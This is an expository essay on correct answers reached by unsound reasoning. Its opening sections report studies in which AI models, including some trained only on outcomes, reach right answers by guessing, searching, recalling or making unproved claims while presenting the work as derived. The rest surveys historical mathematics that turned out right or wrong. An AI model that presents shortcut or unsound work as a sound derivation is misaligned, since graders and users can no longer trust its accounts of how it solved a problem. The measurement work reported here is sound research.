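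For the small outcome-trained model that Mang and colleagues studied, human markers classed 152 of 403 right answers as false positives, or 38 percent. To see whether stronger models had the same problem, the researchers put together a challenge set of 32 questions. They chose questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 then attempted each question once:

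| Model | Right answers | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

One question asks how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

Claude found the correct pair by trial, tried a few alternatives that failed, and claimed that there were no others. A short proof confirms the claim. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab. It equals 32ab only if 1 = 2a, 2 = 2b and 2a = b, so the only pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1.

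These rates can't be taken as typical of the four models, because the researchers chose questions on which a weaker model's unsound methods had worked. The rates do show that stronger models can also reach right answers unsoundly on such questions. The rate for o4-mini may be too high, because the model often wrote very brief solutions and may have left out steps it had worked through.

### Rates in models from 2026

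Ren and colleagues provide some of the newest figures. They gave eleven models difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, from olympiad-level sets and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. A panel of AI judges then looked for shortcuts, meaning solutions that search, guess or recall at the step the problem is supposed to test. Here is how often each model was right, and how many of its right answers the panel attributed to a shortcut:

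| Model | Right answers | Share of these reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

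The share of right answers that came from shortcuts was much higher for the two weakest models, but there was no clear trend among the other nine. The researchers conclude more broadly that the share rises steeply as models get weaker. But GPT-5.5 was right more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, and a slightly higher share of its right answers came from shortcuts. The figure for GPT-4.1 is based on only about 30 right answers.

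Difficulty had a clearer effect. Counting wrong answers as well as right ones, the panel found shortcuts in 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook-level problems, 28.3 percent at contest level and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

Ren and colleagues tested the panel against expert labels for 300 solutions. The panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts that the experts found and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the other solutions. Because it missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged, the researchers describe their rates as lower bounds. But the true rates for the right answers in the table could be higher or lower than those reported. With the error rates from the test, the panel would overstate the number of shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30 percent. Those error rates also may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions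 in the test.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether three of the models could do without shortcuts, by telling them to avoid shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5 percent of the questions, and the share of right answers fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts also fell, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, though it should have risen if the models could have solved the same problems soundly. On contest-level mathematics, it did rise under milder instructions, from 51.9 to 56.2 percent. This suggests that on easier problems the models sometimes take a shortcut when they could have found a proper derivation.

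Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) also involved human experts in their study of physics questions from the same exam, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They found flawed reasoning in 24 of 154 right answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither study covers models released in the autumn of 2026.

### Why the rates are not comparable

Guo and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 50 percent in 2025, and Yeadon and colleagues found a rate of about 16 percent in 2026. This difference does not show that the rate fell, because the two studies used different subjects as well as different models, and the choice of problems alone can change the rate greatly. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the share of right answers with sound reasoning ranged from zero to 58 percent depending on where the problems came from.

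The studies also differ on omitted steps. Guo and colleagues consider a solution unsound if it has a logical gap, and Wang and colleagues count skipping essential steps as a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues look for false statements, so they accept a plausible claim even if it is unproved. A model that writes briefly will therefore do worse in the first two studies than in the third, even if it makes no mistakes.

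Ren and colleagues instead measure shortcuts, which are not the same as unsound reasoning. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. Yet the reasoning can be sound, since a whole number has only one prime factorization and checking the product is enough to confirm the answer. A solution that follows the intended method but contains a mistake, however, may not count as a shortcut. When the researchers ran an ordinary step checker on 117 right answers without shortcuts, it reported errors in 53 percent of them.

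The measured rate of false positives depends on who marks the solutions, even when every marker uses the same list of faults. Among 403 right answers, human markers found 152 false positives and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 185.

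## Unproved mathematics that turned out right

The researchers in those studies knew the right answers before they looked at the reasoning. Mathematicians working on an open problem don't, so when an argument has a gap, they may wait years to learn whether its conclusion is true. The cases below were chosen because their conclusions turned out to be true, so they can't show how often unproved mathematics is right, only what kinds of evidence mathematicians relied on.

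### Euler's infinite polynomial

In 1650 Pietro Mengoli, a professor in Bologna, asked for the sum of the reciprocals of the squares:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This became known as the Basel problem. Adding up the terms is very slow. As Varadarajan (2007), in *Euler and His Work on Infinite Series*, explains, the part still missing after N terms is about 1/N, so six decimal places take about a million terms. John Wallis got as far as 1.645 in 1655. According to Ayoub (1974), in *Euler and the Zeta Function*, Leonhard Euler found a shortcut in 1731, rewriting the sum as

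(log 2)² + 2 × [1/(1² × 2) + 1/(2² × 2²) + 1/(3² × 2³) + …].

Fifteen terms of the new series are enough for six places, and Euler got 1.644934.

He still wanted the exact value. Euler, in *On the sums of series of reciprocals*, presented in 1735, found it by treating a function as if it were a polynomial. A polynomial of degree four with constant term 1 and roots at ±1 and ±2 has to be

(1 − x²)(1 − x²/4) = 1 − (1 + 1/4)x² + x⁴/4.

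The coefficient of x² is −(1/1² + 1/2²), which is minus the sum of the reciprocals of the squared roots, counting each ± pair once.

The function sin x / x has the series

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

and is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler treated the series as a polynomial with infinitely many roots and factored it in the same way:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The coefficient of x² is −1/6 on the left and −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) on the right. The two must be equal, so the sum is π²/6.

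The answer is correct, but the factoring step is unsound, because the zeros of a function and its value at x = 0 don't determine the rest of it. For example, exp(x²) is never zero and equals 1 at x = 0. Multiplying sin x / x by it therefore leaves the zeros and the starting value unchanged, but the series becomes

(1 + x² + …)(1 − x²/6 + …) = 1 + 5x²/6 + …

Euler's step would now give −5π²/6 for the same sum, which is absurd because every term is positive.

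Varadarajan lists an objection of this kind among those that Euler faced. Daniel Bernoulli also pointed out that the sine might have non-real zeros. Ayoub reports that Euler accepted this point and proved that all the zeros are real. That proof still didn't justify the factoring, because multiplying by exp(x²) adds no zeros, real or non-real.

### Why Euler trusted the answer

Euler had good reasons for confidence despite the gap. He already knew the sum to six places, 1.644934, and π²/6 matched it. A faulty method that produced arbitrary numbers between 1 and 2 would match it about one time in a million. Euler also calculated the sum to 20 places by another method, and π²/6 agrees with all of them.

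He then used the method on problems with known answers. The function 1 − sin x is zero at π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2, −7π/2 and so on. Each zero counts twice, because the curve touches the axis there without crossing it. Comparing the coefficients of x gives

(4/π)(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) = 1.

This is Leibniz's series for π, which mathematicians had already established in other ways. Euler called it "a great confirmation" for anyone who thought the method unreliable. Setting the sine equal to 1/√2 instead of 1 gave him another known series, due to Newton:

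1 + 1/3 − 1/5 − 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 − … = π/(2√2).

In *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning*, Siu calls this technique partial confirmation. A doubtful method becomes more convincing when it reproduces a proved result, but it remains doubtful.

The method also produced new identities. Comparing the coefficients of x⁴ in the sine product gives

1 + 1/2⁴ + 1/3⁴ + 1/4⁴ + … = π⁴/90,

or about 1.082323, which is easy to check by adding terms. Euler gave similar formulas for every even power up to the twelfth.

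These checks test the exp(x²) objection. Suppose the correct formula for sin x / x were Euler's product multiplied by exp(cx²), for some c. The sum of 1/n² would then be π²(1/6 + c), so agreement to six places means that c can be at most about one ten-millionth. A factor of exp(cx⁴) would not affect that sum, but it would change the sum of 1/n⁴. The sum for each higher even power tests for another possible factor. No finite number of checks can rule out every such factor, but an error that left the first few sums almost unchanged would be unusual.

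Euler took about ten years to find a satisfactory proof, according to Varadarajan. He wrote the sine as the limit, as n grows, of

[(1 + ix/n)ⁿ − (1 − ix/n)ⁿ] / 2i,

where i is the square root of −1. For each n this is a genuine polynomial, so he could factor it by the ordinary rule and then let n grow. A modern proof adds a justification for taking the limit one factor at a time.

The function exp(x²) shows why that last step needs care. It is the limit of (1 + x²/n)ⁿ, whose zeros all move off to infinity as n grows. Each factor tends to 1, yet the coefficient of x² in the product is 1 for every n. In Euler's polynomials for the sine, the distant zeros contribute too little for this to happen.

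### Ramanujan's letters

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a university degree, sent pages of formulas to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. He gave almost no proofs, and Hardy asked for some. *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, Hardy's 1921 obituary of him, prints the reply. Ramanujan wrote that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and that Hardy would send him to the lunatic asylum if he described his methods. In effect, he asked for outcome grading when he wrote "Verify the results I give" and argued that if they agreed with Hardy's own, there must be some truth in the theory behind them.

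Wolfram, in *Who Was Ramanujan?*, suggests that Ramanujan combined ordinary proof with calculation and a great deal of intuition. His results were mostly right. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, says that Ramanujan's letters contained about 120 theorems and picks out 15 as fairly representative. By then mathematicians had verified 13 of the 15. Of the other two, one was false and one was misleading.

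Among the 13 is this formula:

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = [√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2] × e^(2π/5)

The fraction on the left continues forever, but its first few levels are enough to show that both sides are about 0.998136. Hardy could not prove this formula or two related ones when he first saw them, but he decided they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. G. N. Watson later proved them.

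The false theorem also passes some numerical tests. It concerns the series

1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) = 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ + …

Ramanujan stated that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × [cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)].

Rounding the formula's value to the nearest whole number gives the correct coefficient for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 the formula gives about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the coefficient is 7,336. The theorem is therefore false, though the formula is still a good approximation. Hardy considered it one of Ramanujan's most fruitful mistakes because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers.

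Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were less successful. He had formulas for the number of primes below x and believed that their error stayed small however large x became. He wrote that up to 100 million there would generally be no error, and in some cases an error of 1 or 2. The only checks he quoted were for x = 50, 300 and 1,000, where the errors were 0.2 or less. Hardy shows that the formulas are equivalent for large x and lists errors for one of them of 88 at 10 million, 228 at 90 million and 97 at 100 million. The estimate is excellent, since there are more than 5 million primes below 90 million, but Ramanujan's claim about its error is wrong.

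The mistake came from the zeta function, which extends Euler's sums to other exponents:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Basel sum is ζ(2). Mathematicians can also define ζ(s) for complex values of s, including values where the series has no sum. This extended function has infinitely many complex zeros, and each one adds a wave to the difference between the true number of primes up to x and the smooth estimate. *Srinivasa Ramanujan* explains that Ramanujan's theory was what the theory of primes might be if there were no complex zeros. At x = 1,000 the waves are too small to reveal Ramanujan's mistake.

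In *Hardy to Ramanujan*, a letter that Wolfram dates to December 1913, Hardy told Ramanujan that with so many gaps in the proof it was "no wonder that the result is wrong". But he saw no reason to doubt the results on continued fractions and elliptic functions, where he thought the difficulties were of an entirely different kind.

### A curve count that physicists got right

In 1991 an unproved method from physics gave the right answer to a counting problem after mathematicians had calculated a wrong one. The problem concerns the quintic threefold, a space defined by a single equation of degree 5 in five complex variables, with proportional solutions treated as the same point. A typical quintic threefold contains 2,875 straight lines, a number known since the nineteenth century. It also contains 609,250 conics, or curves of degree 2, which Sheldon Katz counted in 1986. The next step was to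 count the rational curves of degree 3, meaning those that a single variable can trace out.

The physicists Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory. It pairs a space like the quintic with a different "mirror" space, where a hard counting problem turns into a more manageable calculation with integrals. Nobody had proved that the pairing worked in this way. The calculation produced a series:

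5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of curves of degrees 1, 2 and 3, the theory implies that the coefficient of q is n₁, the coefficient of q² is n₁ + 8n₂, and the coefficient of q³ is n₁ + 27n₃. The first gives the 2,875 lines. The second gives

n₂ = (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250,

which matches Katz's count. The third gives

n₃ = (8,564,575,000 − 2,875)/27 = 317,206,375.

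The physicists therefore had two known values supporting their method. The division by 27 also left no remainder, which would happen only about one time in 27 with an arbitrary whole number.

The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had used established geometry and a computer program to do the long calculation. They got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure. They then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375.

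The disagreement gave Ellingsrud and Strømme a reason to look for a mistake, and they knew which number the physicists expected. Even so, fixing a real programming error would be very unlikely to produce that nine-digit number by chance. Later in the 1990s Alexander Givental, and separately Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau, proved the physicists' formula for the whole series.

### The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis

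Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the complex zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Each zero contributes a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster the wave grows. The hypothesis implies that the error in the best smooth estimates of this count is at most roughly the square root of x. Mathematicians had several kinds of evidence for it, but it remained unproved until November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic released a computer-checked proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

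In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that they had checked every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function up to a height of 3 trillion, about 12 trillion zeros, and found each one on the critical line, as the Riemann hypothesis requires. But some irregularities in the zeros grow extremely slowly, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the height. At 3 trillion that double logarithm is only about 3.4, so the search might not have reached the region where an exception could appear.

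Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, and by 2020 other mathematicians had shown that more than five-twelfths of all the nontrivial zeros do. Neither result rules out exceptions. Even a proof that 100 percent of these zeros lie on the line would allow infinitely many exceptions, if they were rare enough.

A heuristic argument based on coin tosses also supported the Riemann hypothesis. Each whole number gets the value 0 if a prime divides it more than once, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. If the nonzero values behaved like fair coin tosses, the size of their total up to x would typically be about the square root of x. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a slightly weaker statement, that for any power of x above 1/2, the size of the total eventually stays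 below that power. The values are not random, so the argument made the hypothesis plausible without proving it.

Perhaps the best theoretical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis came from related problems. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for zeta functions that count the points on curves over finite number systems, and in the 1970s Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions. Their tools did not carry over to Riemann's original function.

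### Turning needles and focusing waves

The Kakeya conjecture had much less numerical support, because it concerns infinitely fine detail. It is about sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Abram Besicovitch showed about a century ago that such a set can have zero area in the plane. The conjecture is that it must still have full dimension, meaning 2 in the plane, 3 in ordinary space and n in n-dimensional space. Dimension here measures how quickly the number of small boxes needed to cover the set increases as the boxes shrink. A set can have full dimension but no area or volume.

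The evidence was mainly special cases. Roy Davies proved the conjecture in the plane in 1971, and Zeev Dvir proved a version over finite number systems in 2008. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. In higher dimensions, mathematicians could prove only that the dimension was at least some number smaller than n.

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. A circular wave that closes in on its centre becomes very tall there, but only for a moment. One measure of a wave's size is the fourth root of the average fourth power of its height. In two dimensions, focusing can multiply this size by about N^(1/4) at a single moment for a wave with wavelength 1/N. Under the conjecture, the growth is smaller than any fixed power of N when the average also runs over a stretch of time. The conjecture includes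 similar bounds for other dimensions and other measures of size.

Local smoothing implies Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem about waves, which in turn implies the Kakeya conjecture. A counterexample to Kakeya in any dimension would therefore have refuted local smoothing, so the proofs of Kakeya in two and three dimensions were successful tests of it, much as Leibniz's series was for Euler's method. There was also direct evidence: Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang published a proof of local smoothing in two dimensions in 2020. But William Minicozzi and Sogge had shown in the 1990s that the corresponding statement fails for waves on some curved spaces, so any proof had to use a property of flat space that those spaces lack.

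In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and with it the restriction and Kakeya conjectures in every dimension. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and a version in the proof-checking language Lean to the next day.

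## Unproved mathematics that turned out wrong

Numerical checks, random models and long runs of failed attempts have also led mathematicians to believe false statements. A list of such cases can't show how often this kind of evidence misleads, but mathematicians can now explain why it did in each case listed here.

### Patterns in small numbers

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat came to believe that 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime for every n. The values for n = 0 to 4 are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, all prime. The claim also had some theory behind it. If m has an odd factor greater than 1, then 2^m + 1 is not prime, as in 2^6 + 1 = 65 = 5 × 13. So 2^m + 1 can be prime only if m is a power of 2, and Fermat believed the converse, that it is prime whenever m is a power of 2.

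The next value is 2^32 + 1 = 4,294,967,297, and in 1732 Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. To confirm that 641 is a factor, let a ≡ b mean that a and b differ by a multiple of 641. Since 641 = 5 × 2^7 + 1, we have 5 × 2^7 ≡ −1, and taking fourth powers gives 5^4 × 2^28 ≡ 1. But 641 is also 5^4 + 2^4, so 5^4 ≡ −2^4. Substituting this gives −2^32 ≡ 1, so 641 divides 2^32 + 1.

Fermat conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime, but the five cases he had, n = 0 to n = 4, were weak evidence because small numbers are often prime. A number near N has about a 1/log N chance of being prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Nobody knew this in Fermat's day. Each of his numbers is roughly the square of the one before, so the chance halves each time, from about 1 in 11 for n = 4 to 1 in 22 for n = 5 and 1 in 44 for n = 6. These figures are too low because Fermat's numbers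 have no small prime factors, but the corrected chances still shrink fast enough that the primes should soon run out. The numbers for n = 5 to n = 32 are all composite.

Richard Guy collected many patterns of this kind in 1988 to illustrate his joking "strong law of small numbers": "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." In one, you mark n points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside it. For n = 1 to 5 the lines cut the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but for n = 6 there are only 31.

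The true formula adds the first five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle. Up to n = 5, the row has at most five entries, so the formula adds the whole row, whose sum is always a power of 2. At n = 6, the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the formula leaves out the last 1. Because the doubling rule and the true formula agree on the first five cases, checking those cases cannot distinguish them, however carefully it is done.

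Checking far more cases may not be enough either. In 1919 George Pólya considered whether, for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Pólya didn't claim that the statement was true, but he showed that it would imply the Riemann hypothesis. The statement holds for more than 900 million values of n and first fails at n = 906,150,257.

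The long run of successes occurs because numbers with an odd count of prime factors lead by about 0.68√n on average. The zeros of the zeta function add oscillations to this lead, as they do to the count of primes. The oscillations are usually too weak to cancel the lead, but occasionally enough of them line up to do so. At n = 906,316,571, the average lead would be about 20,600, but numbers with an even count are ahead by 829.

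C. Brian Haselgrove disproved the statement in 1958 without finding a specific counterexample, though he estimated that one lay near 1.8 × 10^361. R. Sherman Lehman found one just above 906 million two years later, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest in 1980.

### Effects that grow too slowly to see

Nobody could have found the next kind of counterexample by counting. The logarithmic integral li(x), which is the area under the curve 1/log t up to x, is a very good estimate of the number of primes up to x. In every table it is slightly too large:

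| x | Amount by which li(x) is too large | √x / log x |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 130 | 72 |
| 10^8 | 754 | 543 |
| 10^10 | 3,104 | 4,343 |
| 10^12 | 38,263 | 36,191 |

Early in the twentieth century, the number of primes up to x seemed always to be less than the logarithmic integral li(x), but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that it overtakes li(x) infinitely often.

The estimate li(x) is usually too large because it approximates a total that includes powers of primes as well as primes. In that total, each prime counts as 1, each square of a prime as 1/2, each cube as 1/3 and so on. The squares alone add about √x / log x, which is the last column of the table. The waves from the zeta function's zeros are also around that size, but Littlewood showed that the ratio of their peaks to √x / log x keeps growing at least as fast as a multiple of log log log x. This triple logarithm grows without limit,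 but it is only about 1.2 when x is a trillion and 1.9 when x is 10^316.

Littlewood's proof didn't show where the first crossing was. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the unproved Riemann hypothesis, that it came before 10^(10^(10^34)). Later calculations found a crossing near 1.4 × 10^316 and ruled out any below 10^19. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated in 1994 that the primes are ahead for only about 0.00000026 of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even a random sample of enormous numbers would therefore probably have supported the false law.

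The Mertens conjecture failed for a similar reason. It concerns the total in the coin-toss argument for the Riemann hypothesis, where each number without a repeated prime factor adds +1 or −1. Thomas Stieltjes suggested in a letter of 1885, and Franz Mertens in print in 1897, that for every n above 1 the total for the numbers up to n lies between −√n and √n. That would have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which allows slightly larger totals.

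Mertens had a table of the first 10,000 values, and computers have since extended the check to 10^16 without finding an exception. The highest positive total known, relative to √n, is 50,286 at n = 7,766,842,813, or 57 percent of √n. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele nevertheless proved that the total must sometimes exceed √n. They used an algorithm to find where the strongest waves nearly line up, and calculated that their sum there was too large. Seungki Kim and Phong Nguyen showed in 2024 that the first exception is below a number with about 8.5 quintillion digits, but nobody had found a specific one.

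The behavior of coin tosses should have made mathematicians suspicious of the conjecture. As the number n of fair tosses grows, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n, because its largest values grow like √(n log log n).

But the coin-toss model didn't fit the table well. About 61 percent of numbers have no repeated prime factor, and with that many tosses the total would exceed √n about one time in five. The actual totals varied much less, so someone who trusted the table had reason to reject the model. In the 1990s Steve Gonek proposed that the largest totals grow like √n × (log log log n)^(5/4). If so, the model correctly predicted that the conjecture would fail, but it predicted failure too early.

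### Random primes and real ones

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed a random model of the primes, in which each number n is prime with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. The model is wrong in detail, since it allows 100 and 101 both to be prime, but mathematicians expected the errors to average out over a long enough stretch. It predicts that a stretch of length (log x)³ near x should contain about (log x)² primes, with the percentage error shrinking to zero as x grows. In 1943 Atle Selberg proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that predictions of this sort hold for almost all stretches.

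Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the predicted counts of primes in short intervals don't hold for all such intervals. They fail because divisibility by small primes follows a regular pattern among neighbouring numbers. A stretch of a trillion consecutive numbers contains, on average, about 40.6 billion with no prime factor below a million. The first trillion numbers contain only 37.6 billion, or 7.5 percent fewer, because the only ones that qualify are 1 and the primes above a million.

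Let P be the product of all the primes below a million. Adding a multiple of P to a number doesn't change which of those primes divide it, so the trillion numbers after any multiple of P have the same shortage of candidates as the first trillion. Over many multiples of P, each candidate position holds a prime about equally often, so some of these stretches must also have too few primes.

Maier used larger and larger versions of this construction, and others with too many candidates instead of too few. He showed that for stretches whose length is log x raised to any fixed power greater than 1, the percentage error does not shrink to zero as x grows. Nobody would have noticed this by counting, because even in the example P has more than 430,000 digits.

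Cramér had also used his model to conjecture that the largest gaps between primes near x are about (log x)² long. Maier's theorem weakened the case for this conjecture but didn't refute it. Andrew Granville later adjusted the model to account for divisibility by small primes and argued that the largest gaps should be at least 12 percent longer than Cramér conjectured.

Two plausible claims about primes can also contradict each other. Hardy and Littlewood published two conjectures in 1923:

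- **Patterns:** any pattern of spacings that divisibility doesn't rule out occurs among the primes infinitely often. For example, one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3, so 3, 5, 7 is the only such triple. Nothing rules out n, n + 2 and n + 6, which gives 5, 7, 11 and 11, 13, 17.
- **Crowding:** no later stretch of y consecutive numbers contains more primes than the stretch from 1 to y.

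The crowding conjecture fits the fact that primes become rarer, and it agrees with every count. But in the 1970s Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that it and the pattern conjecture can't both be true. For some lengths, a permitted pattern has more members than there are primes up to that length. One known pattern has 447 members within 3,159 consecutive numbers, while there are only 446 primes up to 3,159. If the pattern conjecture is true, infinitely many stretches of that length contain 447 primes, which is more than the crowding conjecture allows.

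Number theorists have generally suspected that the crowding conjecture, not the pattern conjecture, is false. The pattern conjecture also predicts how often each pattern occurs, and counts of twin primes and other short patterns agree closely with those predictions. The same predictions put the first stretch with 447 primes between about 10^174 and 10^1198, so the counts that agree with the crowding conjecture cover numbers far too small to test it.

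### Conditions that nobody had stated

Some arguments worked in familiar cases because those cases met a condition that nobody had noticed. In his 1821 textbook, Augustin-Louis Cauchy argued that if a series of continuous functions (functions without jumps) has a sum, the sum is also continuous. He split the sum into its first n terms and a remainder. The first n terms change only slightly when x does, and the remainder is tiny when n is large, so he concluded that the whole sum can change only slightly.

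The sequence x, x², x³, … shows the gap in Cauchy's argument. It becomes a series if each term is the difference between one power and the next. Each power is continuous for x between 0 and 1. As n grows, xⁿ tends to 0 if x is less than 1 but stays at 1 if x = 1, so the limit has a jump. The smallest n that brings xⁿ below 0.01 is 44 at x = 0.9, 459 at x = 0.99 and 4,603 at x = 0.999. No single n works for every x below 1, but Cauchy's argument requires one.

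Cauchy's claim is true of power series, such as the one for sin x, inside the range where they converge, and mathematicians used these series most. He relied on the claim in his treatment of the binomial series and reached a correct conclusion. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception in 1826, the series sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …, whose sum jumps at x = π. Mathematicians worked out the missing condition, now called uniform convergence, in the 1840s, and Cauchy added a version of it to his theorem in 1853.

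In 1848 Jakob Steiner overlooked a different kind of requirement when he calculated how many conics (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas) touch five given conics. A conic's equation has six coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same number leaves the curve unchanged, so five conditions should be enough to leave a finite number of curves. Each condition is an equation in the coefficients. If five such equations have finitely many common solutions, the number of solutions, counting complex and repeated ones, is the product of the equations' degrees. The equation for touching a given conic has degree 6, so Steiner got 6^5 = 7,776.

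The right number is 3,264. Steiner's equations also have solutions that aren't proper conics, such as (x + y − 1)² = 0, which is a straight line counted twice. A double line meets any conic in repeated points, and this satisfies the equation for touching that conic. Every double line therefore satisfies all five conditions, so there are infinitely many solutions and multiplying the degrees isn't valid.

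Simpler problems show when the method breaks down. Passing through a given point is a condition of degree 1, and touching a given line has degree 2:

| Conics that | Product of degrees | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| pass through 5 points | 1 | 1 |
| pass through 4 points and touch 1 line | 2 | 2 |
| pass through 3 points and touch 2 lines | 4 | 4 |
| pass through 2 points and touch 3 lines | 8 | 4 |
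| pass through 1 point and touch 4 lines | 16 | 2 |
| touch 5 lines | 32 | 1 |

The method works with three or more points, because no straight line passes through three points chosen at random. With two points or fewer, it fails because a double line can satisfy every condition. Someone who had tried the method only on the first three problems would have had good reason to trust it.

The table also leads to the right answer. In the 1860s Michel Chasles found that touching a conic counts as twice the condition of passing through a point plus twice the condition of touching a line. Expanding the fifth power of this sum gives

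32 × (1 + 5×2 + 10×4 + 10×4 + 5×2 + 1) = 32 × 102 = 3,264,

where the numbers 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1 come from the last column. Using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 from the middle column instead gives 32 × 243, which is Steiner's 7,776.

### When nobody can find a faster method

When nobody has found a fast way to solve a problem, computer scientists often believe that it is hard. In 3-SAT, the computer has to set each of n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and before October 2026 the best methods took about 1.31ⁿ. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some c above 0, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Under a strong version, SETH, c gets as close to 1 as you like when the conditions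 offer more alternatives, so no method is much faster than trying every combination.

The computer scientist Bill Gasarch drafted a list of reasons for believing ETH about two years before it was disproved, and published it afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and he thought none existed. He had another reason to believe the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, which was that a fast method for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in the large class NP. He wished he had a similar theorem to support ETH.

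Researchers knew that the stronger version was uncertain. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow listed SETH among the assumptions that nobody could be completely confident about, though he thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models refuted ETH, and SETH with it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new running time as

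2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Ignoring the constant hidden by the O, the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n. That factor eventually falls below any fixed c, but very slowly, from about 0.71 when n is a million to 0.36 when n is 10^100. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation by a Claude model. Both companies produced versions of their refutations that a computer could check.

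No experiment with this algorithm could have cast doubt on ETH. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The attempts failed because nobody had thought of the right method. Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

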